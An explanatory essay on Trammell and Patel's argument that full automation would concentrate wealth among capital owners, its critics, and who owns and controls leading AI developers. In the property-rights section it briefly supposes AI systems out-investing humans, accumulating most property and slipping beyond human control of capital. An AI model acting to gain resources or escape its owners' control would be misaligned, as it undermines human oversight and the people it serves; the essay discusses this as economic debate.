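In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concluded that if machines fully replaced human labour, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments intervened. They made no claim about when that would happen.

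The argument would apply even if no company had a monopoly and all training data were taken with permission. If competition drove the price of every AI product down to cost, the owners of the machines would still earn an ordinary return on them.

### Piketty's spiral

Trammell and Patel start from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, because they can pay for better managers and have access to better investments. From 1980 to 2010, for example, larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, and the largest earned unusually high returns.

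Concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes unequal only if the asset earns a lot of money. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, with almost no effect on inequality. Piketty's spiral therefore depends on the share of income that goes to capital, which in rich countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. If that share shrinks as the rich accumulate more capital, the spiral corrects itself.

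Trammell and Patel illustrate the correction with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another well earns more. But if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before, and the gains go to everyone who uses water. Capital that needs workers works the same way. When hammers are plentiful, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, and the hands become more valuable.

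### How easily machines replace workers

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5. Economists call capital and labour substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

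In a standard model, the elasticity *s* stays constant and each machine and worker earns what one more of them would add to output. It follows that

capital income ÷ labour income = *c* × (*K*/*L*)^((*s* − 1)/*s*)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour and *c* is a constant. When *s* is below 1, the exponent is negative, so accumulating capital reduces the owners' share. When *s* is above 1, the exponent is positive and accumulation raises their share.

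Suppose capital receives a third of all income, so that owners get $1 for every $2 that workers get, and the ratio is 0.5. Then capital per worker grows tenfold. If *s* is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to 0.05, and the capital share drops to about 5%. If *s* is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of 10. It rises to 1.58, which makes the capital share about 61%. The same model also shows what happens to the amounts people receive:

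| Elasticity | Capital share after the tenfold rise | Total capital income | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.2 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 2 | 61% | 5.4 times as high | 1.7 times as high |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, a tenfold increase in machines cuts the owners' total income from them to a fifth of what it was. If the elasticity is 2, the same increase lowers workers' share of income from 67% to 39% but raises their wages by about 70%.

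Wages can also fall in a model with more inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) adds ordinary equipment to AI and labour. In its model, more AI lowers labour's share of income once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour passes 1, but it lowers wages only once the elasticity passes about 3. It is therefore much easier to defend a forecast that income will shift from workers to owners than one that workers will become poorer.

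### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

Piketty believed the elasticity had been above 1 for centuries. Trammell and Patel side with his critics and cite strong evidence. One review collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as we would expect if capital and labour were complements.

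Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which also suggests that labour has been scarce. If a country had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would concentrate on the robots.

In the formula, *L* is best understood as the amount of effective work rather than the number of people. If it were the number of people, an elasticity of 0.5 would imply that the capital share should have almost vanished, which it hasn't, because capital per worker has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution. Software that lets one accountant do the work of ten raises *L* as much as hiring nine more accountants would. If such improvements keep pace with the growth of capital, *K*/*L* stays about the same and so do the shares.

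According to Trammell and Patel, Piketty's only evidence for a high elasticity comes from Britain and France in the mid-20th century. Both countries had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now, and the capital share dipped, whereas it should have risen if capital and labour were complements. But governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, which could have lowered its returns. The economist Matthew Rognlie also found that the pattern reverses if one leaves out housing and accounts properly for depreciation and the prices of capital goods. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cautions, based on Rognlie's later work, that housing and markups (prices above cost) explain much of the measured rise in the capital share. A rising capital share is therefore weak evidence that machines have begun to replace labour.

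### What full automation changes

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and even be paid well, but production would no longer depend on them. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, because other robots could build, run and repair them. The elasticity would be well above 1, and the capital share would climb towards 100%.

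No industry is close to this. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell gave the example of American computers and electronics. Capital receives only about half of the income from these products when everyone in the supply chain is counted, including the people who make the machines that make the machines, and that share has been very stable.

If wages became a negligible part of income, incomes would become as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

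They expect the result to be worse than 0.75, because the rich and the poor own different kinds of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually the family home, which contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Company shares would benefit far more from automation, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the bottom half own 1%.

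Altman expects land to become more expensive in an age of abundance, which would help homeowners. Trammell and Patel reply that the very rich may bid up the price of a beautiful beach but won't want a million ordinary houses around Kansas City. Buyers of such houses pay mostly for the building or for being near other people, rather than for the land itself. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

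### Why the gap would keep growing

Inequality might be high but stable if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, but Trammell and Patel doubt that everyone would. Suppose two families each own $1 million, which earns 10% a year. One reinvests 80% of its income and the other 50%. After 50 years the first family is about four times as rich as the second, and after a century it is about 17 times as rich. In today's economy, widespread saving pushes returns down and wages up, which helps people who have only their labour to sell, but this would no longer happen under full automation.

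Large fortunes have often broken up because heirs spent them or because new entrepreneurs overtook the old rich. Trammell and Patel expect both to become less common. Families can already use trusts to keep descendants from spending an inheritance quickly. Once the best entrepreneurs are AI systems, the profits from new companies will go to those who already own the AI.

Small investors may also earn lower returns than large ones. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay. Trammell and Patel link this to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. A large fund can pay experts to investigate a secretive start-up, but someone with $500 to invest can't. This part of the argument looks weaker than the rest, and Trammell has since played it down. On the podcast, he said that private firms still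 made up less than a fifth of the market and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. He guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier.

Trammell also pointed out that high returns would turn even small savings into large sums. At 30% a year, $10,000 would grow to about $138,000 in ten years. A family with some shares would benefit greatly, even if it fell further and further behind the richest, but the quarter of Americans who have no wealth to invest would gain nothing from these returns.

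### What poor countries would lose

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers and could make them more productive by importing existing machines and methods. South Korea and its neighbours began by exporting simple goods made with cheap labour, then moved to more complex ones.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warned that AI could close this route. A company has little reason to build a factory where wages are low if the factory needs no workers. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a country that exports textiles and uses the money to import food. If machines elsewhere make textiles more cheaply, its workers' wages could fall too low to buy enough food. A government can tax the winners in its country to compensate the losers, but no world government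 exists to do this between countries.

Trammell and Patel are more pessimistic. Because labour would no longer be scarce, they expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. A country with a twentieth as much capital per person as the United States would have about a twentieth of the income per person and would never catch up.

Trammell and Patel think natural resources would offer little help, since they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries. But in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, resources could matter enormously in the long run. People keep building machines until the return falls to the minimum that savers will accept. If machines can perfectly replace workers, wages can't rise above the cost of the machines, so all the long-run gains go to owners of things that nobody can manufacture,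 such as land and minerals. Trammell and Patel accept that resources would eventually earn nearly all income, but they think the share could stay low for a long time. The two papers agree that workers would lose their importance but differ on which owners would gain most, and when.

On the podcast, Trammell advised poor countries to buy shares in the world economy soon, and said he would prioritize this over retraining. The economist Alex Imas, the other guest, added that the right investment depends on where the profits end up. Electricity enriched the businesses that used it more than the companies that supplied it, whereas social media platforms kept most of the profits. If open-weight models stay close to the best closed ones, AI may resemble electricity, and Nigeria could share in the gains by buying a broad index fund.

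### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel adopt Piketty's remedy, a progressive tax on capital, which takes a larger percentage from larger fortunes. They call it "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme and argue it would have to be global.

Owners can already avoid a national tax by investing elsewhere, though this takes time. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would take most of a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. At a return of 100%, it would take a year at most. Robot factories could also be built where there are no skilled workers, and perhaps in international waters or space. Other countries can now punish a tax haven with little harm to themselves because its economy is small, but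 a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

The tax would also slow growth, since growth in an automated economy comes mostly from reinvested profits. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth, but in a note added in January 2026 they acknowledged that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid the slowdown in a simple model. Such a tax could keep everyone well supplied, but it wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating.

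### Rising is not the same as reaching 100%

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income. But in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that a share of 70% or 80% is very different from one near 100%, and that the essay he is criticizing jumps from one to the other. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, labour's share vanishes only if capital keeps growing without limit. That requires the return on one more machine to always exceed depreciation plus the return owners require for postponing consumption.

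The formula's model shows how demanding this is. Suppose the elasticity is 2, the capital share starts at a third, and machines initially return 15% of their cost each year before depreciation. As owners add machines, that return falls towards 5% but never below it. If owners lose 5% a year to wear and require another 3% to compensate them for waiting, they stop adding machines when the return reaches 8%. By then capital has grown about elevenfold and the capital share is about 62%. But suppose a moderate improvement in technology made each machine as productive as two old ones at the same cost. The return would then never fall below 10%, so owners would keep adding machines forever, and the economy would enter Trammell and Patel's spiral instead of stabilising.

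Albrecht thinks fast progress makes the limit harder to escape, because new AI hardware makes old hardware obsolete. If hardware loses 30% of its value each year, owners need a return of about 33%. But an obsolete chip, unlike a worn-out one, still works. If it lost value because an equally good chip now costs 30% less, the same amount of saving also buys more chips than it did last year. Computing power may therefore keep growing even if returns disappoint investors.

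Even if Albrecht is right about the endpoint, a capital share of 70% would be far above the historical range. Most income would go to owners, and families without assets would depend on a labor share less than half as large as today's. His objection applies more to the claim that inequality would grow without limit than to the claim that ownership would become much more important.

### Who would bear the tax

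Albrecht also objects that a tax on capital could hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If a government takes half of their returns, they will fund only machines that earn at least 8% before tax. Firms install fewer machines, workers produce less and wages fall, while savers still get their 4% on whatever they invest. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more capital shrinks when its cost rises. A worldwide treaty would stop investors from moving their money, but they could still choose to save less.

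Albrecht sees a contradiction here, because Trammell and Patel's spiral requires capital to respond strongly to high returns, yet they also need it to stay put when taxed. His argument is persuasive while most people still live on wages, but much less so once labour earns almost nothing, because there are few wages left to lose. It also leaves out how the government spends the revenue. Workers could, for example, lose $2,000 a year in pay but receive $5,000 from the tax. Korinek and Stiglitz raise the same concern about capital taxes but note that public investment may more than make up for the damage.

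Albrecht's result also assumes that the return savers require does not fall as they get richer. He calls this a reasonable long-run benchmark but acknowledges that it could fail.

### Work that people want from other people

Machines that could do every job might still not replace workers if customers prefer people. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, argues this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026). The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, as workers moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson expects people to keep wanting art, company and entertainment from other people, partly because machine-made versions will be so common.

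On the podcast, Imas described an experiment that supports this but also suggests a limit. People offered real money for art prints, and they offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When the researchers told them there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI print. Buyers seemed to value a connection with the artist, which mass production weakened. Such a preference might help a portrait painter but probably not a factory worker.

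Imas does not think such work has to be artistic. Software might handle a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, for example, while patients still pay for a human to explain the result and comfort them.

The elasticity of substitution can describe customers' choices as well as a factory's. If robot-made goods become almost free and people soon have as many as they want, they will spend most of their money on the human services that remain scarce, and the labour share could rise. If they keep finding new robot-made things to buy, the labour share will fall. Trammell gives the example of a medieval Mongolian predicting the effects of automation, who thinks only of horses, yogurt and yurts and so might conclude that people will soon have enough of these and spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share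 of spending.

Evidence from computing is mixed. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet according to research that Patel cites, the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. But Patel says that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips were available, because improved AI models had made it useful for more valuable work.

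The tastes of the few people who save most might matter more than everyone else's. If they want more machines and few human services, their preferences will increasingly determine where money goes. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres. Trammell still expects singers and people in similar work to keep a negligible share, but he said that it "could go either way". That is much less confident than the essay's claim that the capital share will rise to 1.

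### Whether property rights would survive

Thompson also finds it strange to imagine AI that can do everything but remains under human control and obeys the property laws of 2025. In *Dos Capital* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expands this into a longer list of hidden assumptions: humans survive and remain the main owners of capital, they can invest sensibly even though AI outthinks them, and courts respect their property however large it grows. He says the conclusion obviously follows from these assumptions, but that one shouldn't grant them.

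His most effective criticism concerns ownership by AI systems. If AI systems could own property, the ones that invested best would gradually acquire most of it, for the same reason that Trammell and Patel expect patient families to overtake spendthrift ones. If the law barred them from owning anything, they might struggle to do business for others. A government that no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers might also stop protecting their property. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep enough power by other means to defend democracy, but they offer little detail.

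The critics also disagree about whether extreme inequality would be bad if everyone were rich. Thompson asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they met everyone's material needs. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his wealth and no ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He worries more that great wealth turns into political power. He thinks people without wages or capital would need some redistribution to survive, but that a very small tax would pay for it in such a rich world.

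### How long the transition takes

A slow transition would give people time to save and governments time to agree on taxes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform such institutions where possible rather than wait for them to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

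This argument applies to predictions of sudden change, which Trammell and Patel don't make. Their conclusion could be right about the 22nd century even if little changes for 30 years. Institutions would alter the final outcome only if they kept people necessary permanently. A law allowing only human doctors to prescribe drugs, for example, would preserve demand for doctors as effectively as a technical limit on AI. Trammell expects most such rules to be temporary, because places with more efficient AI-run institutions will outcompete the others.

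In the meantime, the "so-so" automation that worries Acemoglu might create too little wealth to compensate the people who lose their jobs. Trammell thinks this is possible but unlikely to be widespread, since AI good enough to replace entire professions would probably also make the economy grow very fast. But a poor country might lose its export industries while the growth happens elsewhere.

### What one has to believe

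Trammell and Patel's essay supports two conclusions. The one that needs less evidence is that most people's incomes will come to depend mainly on what they own or what the government gives them. For that to happen, machines must become cheap substitutes for most human work, buyers must accept them, and the law must let firms use them. Capital must also keep growing well beyond its present level. Capital's share of income doesn't have to reach 100%, and returns can eventually fall.

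The stronger conclusion, that the heirs of today's richest people will own nearly everything, requires several further beliefs:

1. Returns on new machines stay high enough for capital to grow without limit.
2. The same families keep saving more than others, or earning higher returns, for generations.
3. Wars, wasteful heirs and new rivals no longer break up large fortunes.
4. Human owners keep control of their property, even from AI systems that are better at managing it.
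5. Governments protect that property but do not tax it heavily.

The last two are hard to combine. A state that can protect one family's claim to much of the world's capital can also tax that capital, and if voters still control the state, nearly all of them would gain from the tax. The strong conclusion is most plausible if voters lose control of the state but the owners somehow keep control of it.

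## Who owns and controls advanced AI

Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation the gains would go to whoever already owned capital, so it matters who owns the AI industry now. Owning part of a company gives someone a claim on its profits and on the proceeds of a sale, while control is the power to choose its directors and, through them, what it does. Most people with a stake in AI companies have no control over them, and several of the people in control own surprisingly little.

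### Chips

The AI industry is most concentrated near the start of its supply chain. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC uses them to manufacture nearly all the leading AI processors outside China, including those designed by Nvidia and its rivals. If either ASML or TSMC stopped work, most of the industry would soon stop growing. Although these companies dominate their markets, their shares are widely held. None of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia has a controlling shareholder, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, owns less than 4% of it.

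Nvidia also has more competition than its reputation suggests. *Who owns the world's compute?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google has about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. Google's chips therefore make up almost a fifth of the world's AI compute. Since 2024, Nvidia has also depended on four or five customers for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Several of these customers design their own chips, which helps them bargain over price.

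### Compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. By the standards of American competition law, ownership is probably not highly concentrated. Regulators add up the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000, and under their 2023 merger guidelines a market is highly concentrated only above 1,800. If Google has 25% and the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the five contribute about 1,150. An uneven split and the smaller owners would add perhaps 100 or 200.

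AI developers often use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use separately for five frontier developers, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

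| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together, the five leading developers were using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total above 15 million in January 2026, so their share was at most about two fifths. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, choose advertisements or serve other cloud customers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so the developers' share may rise.

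A company that rents out compute can't tell an AI developer what to build, but it can refuse to renew the contract. Renting from several providers reduces that risk, and both OpenAI and Anthropic do so. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relies mostly on Amazon and Google and has added SpaceX, though Google and SpaceX also sell competing frontier models.

All these figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts and analysts' guesses. It leaves out chips smuggled into China and assigns a sizeable minority of the world's compute to unnamed "other" owners. It also attributes some data centres to a single technology company even though outside investors own part of them.

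### Frontier models and their imitators

The five developers in the table keep most of their best models closed, so customers can use them but can't inspect, alter or keep them. How much power this gives the developers depends partly on how soon someone else publishes an equally good model that anyone can download.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until someone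 releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November.

Open-weight developers were once much further behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that they took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in late 2022.

Other tests show longer lags than Raschka's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, and found a similar one in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public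 but eight to ten when they were secret. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes without meaning to, so the secret tests are probably more reliable. Raschka also points out that closed developers may reach a given score privately before they release anything, so his estimate of three months is best treated as a minimum.

Open weights spread control over how people use AI much further than control over what gets built. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't raise the price or take the model back. But anyone who wants to run the model still needs chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let companies with more data centres serve those customers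 instead. The next version also depends on whoever can afford to train it, and in the United States the leader is now Amazon, already one of the five largest owners of compute.

### OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders with a claim on its profits. The founders said it would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

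In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that would unduly concentrate power. It also promised that if another safety-conscious group came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that group and help it. The charter stated OpenAI's intentions but gave outsiders no contract to enforce.

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. A cap that high would not limit the returns from an ordinary success. It was meant for a world in which AI did most of the work and its owners collected most of the income,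 the outcome that worries Trammell and Patel.

The board used its authority in November 2023 to dismiss Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote on the decision. But more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the decision last without employees willing to work for his replacement.

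In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped company with an uncapped public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) links to a report that puts Microsoft's share at 27%. Investors and employees own the rest.

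By exchanging the capped structure for a 26% stake, the foundation accepted a smaller share if OpenAI is extremely successful in return for a larger one if it is moderately successful. In a simplified example where the caps limited all investors together to $1 trillion, a total payout of $500 billion could have left the foundation with nothing under the old structure, while a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. The foundation also has rights to further shares if the company does extremely well, which would narrow the difference.

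The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But when the restructuring took effect, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. A tax filing described in the same report valued the foundation's assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States. It gave away about $41 million that year. Comparing its giving with its assets is a little unfair, since it began the year with $14 million on hand and its wealth is in shares it can't easily sell.

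Musk sued to undo the conversion and lost because a jury found that he had filed too late, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). The verdict was therefore not based on whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Altman still describes the goal in similar terms. When OpenAI took its first formal step towards going public in June 2026, he published a post arguing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

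### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, tried to write its promise into its share structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before offering shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. A special share lets the trust elect a majority of the directors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

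The seven founders control most of what remains. They jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. On a board of seven, for example, the trust would pick at least four directors and the founders could pick the others. Public shareholders couldn't outvote the founders to elect a director, however many ordinary shares they bought. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the votes from their share are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The special share lapses after the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

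The founders' voting control of Anthropic does not depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all, so the founders together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the votes.

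It's less clear how far the trust could restrain the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them, since employees receive shares that can vote on certain limited matters. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to quit, and Anthropic's staff would have a formal role in a similar dispute. The trust can resist outside investors more easily than it can resist the founders and staff together, at least until enough founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that, but thinks its members look better suited to general governance than to AI safety.

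Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes as a more serious commitment than OpenAI's foundation. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so losing a job to Claude would not give someone the right to sue on these grounds.

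### Founder control and public listings

Founders have similar power at other developers, but they don't share it with a trust. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta and controls more than half of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, gave him shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. Tesla has only one class of shares, and Musk pressed its shareholders for a bigger stake partly to gain more say over the robots he was building. In November 2025 they approved a pay package that could raise his stake to about a quarter.

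| Developer | Who owns it | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft (27%), the OpenAI Foundation (26%), other investors and staff | The foundation |
| Anthropic | The founders (about 10%), other investors, staff, business partners | The trust chooses a majority and the founders choose the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Mostly Page and Brin |
| Meta | Its shareholders, including Zuckerberg (under 15%) | Zuckerberg |
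| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's shareholders, including Musk | Musk |

About two dozen people choose most of the directors at the five leading American developers, counting the founders, Anthropic's four current trustees and the foundation's eight or so directors. Some of these people answer to no one who could remove them.

Public listings have done little to spread control of AI companies. They force companies to publish accounts and explain who governs them, and they let ordinary savers buy shares. In November, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, which would raise about $60 billion for roughly 5% of the company. But it warns in its prospectus that buyers' votes will generally not affect any outcome. This is increasingly common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared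 with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Buyers haven't obviously suffered financially. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed slightly. Perhaps founders run companies better when nobody can dismiss them, or perhaps only the founders of very promising companies can secure that protection.

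OpenAI remains private. *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reported that OpenAI had put off its own listing, probably until 2027.

### What governments can compel

Governments have power over all of these companies, mostly to forbid things and demand information. The United States bars chip companies from selling their best processors to China, which is why Nvidia and AMD designed weaker ones for that market. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test those models and order them off the European market. China requires companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launching them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because state law protects charitable assets, and they obtained safety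 commitments before letting it go ahead.

It is harder for a government to force a company to act against its wishes. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the US president order firms to put government contracts first, but lawyers disagree about whether it could force a developer to supply a model on terms the developer rejects. Courts also restrain officials. For example, a judge refused to make Google sell Chrome. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an August 2026 federal court ruling that the Department of War unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, which can cut a company off from military business.

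A government can buy shares, as the United States did when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a financial interest but little control. At a company like Meta, even a large shareholder couldn't outvote the founder.

### Who owns the shares

The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025. Their wealth totaled $54.5 trillion that quarter and $55.0 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

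Shares are much more concentrated than wealth in general, since most middle-class wealth is in houses and pensions. The richest 0.1%, or about 135,000 households, held $13.3 trillion in shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). That total was 18% higher than a year before, and comes to an average of nearly $100 million per household.

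These figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, which the Federal Reserve counts separately, so they understate how many people benefit when AI companies prosper. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are among the largest holdings of American index funds, and a nurse with a retirement account probably owns a little of each. Citizens of other countries have stakes too. Norway's state fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares.

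However, an index fund would give savers only a very small stake in a newly listed developer. These funds usually weight a company by the value of the shares that outsiders can trade. If $60 billion of Anthropic's shares were tradable in an American market worth roughly $70 trillion, a $100,000 retirement account would contain about $86 of them. At the middle of the expected price range, each founder's stake would be worth nearly $18 billion. The account's holding would grow as early investors sold. Fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard usually vote the shares on savers' behalf, so a few firms cast many of the votes in large companies even though millions of people share the ownership.

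Ordinary savers have also been unable to invest in private AI developers during the years when these companies grew fastest. Trammell and Patel think this kind of exclusion may widen inequality.

### AI fortunes and the autumn fall

The Swiss bank UBS counted just over 3,300 billionaires in its December 2026 report, with a combined wealth of $19.7 trillion, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier. *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world* (Hong, 2026) explains that UBS singled out 440 "moonshot billionaires" who put large sums into risky new technologies. They hold $5.6 trillion, and AI accounts for nearly 40% of that, or about $2.2 trillion, which is 11% of all billionaire wealth. Other billionaires also own AI shares, so AI's total share of billionaire wealth must be higher.

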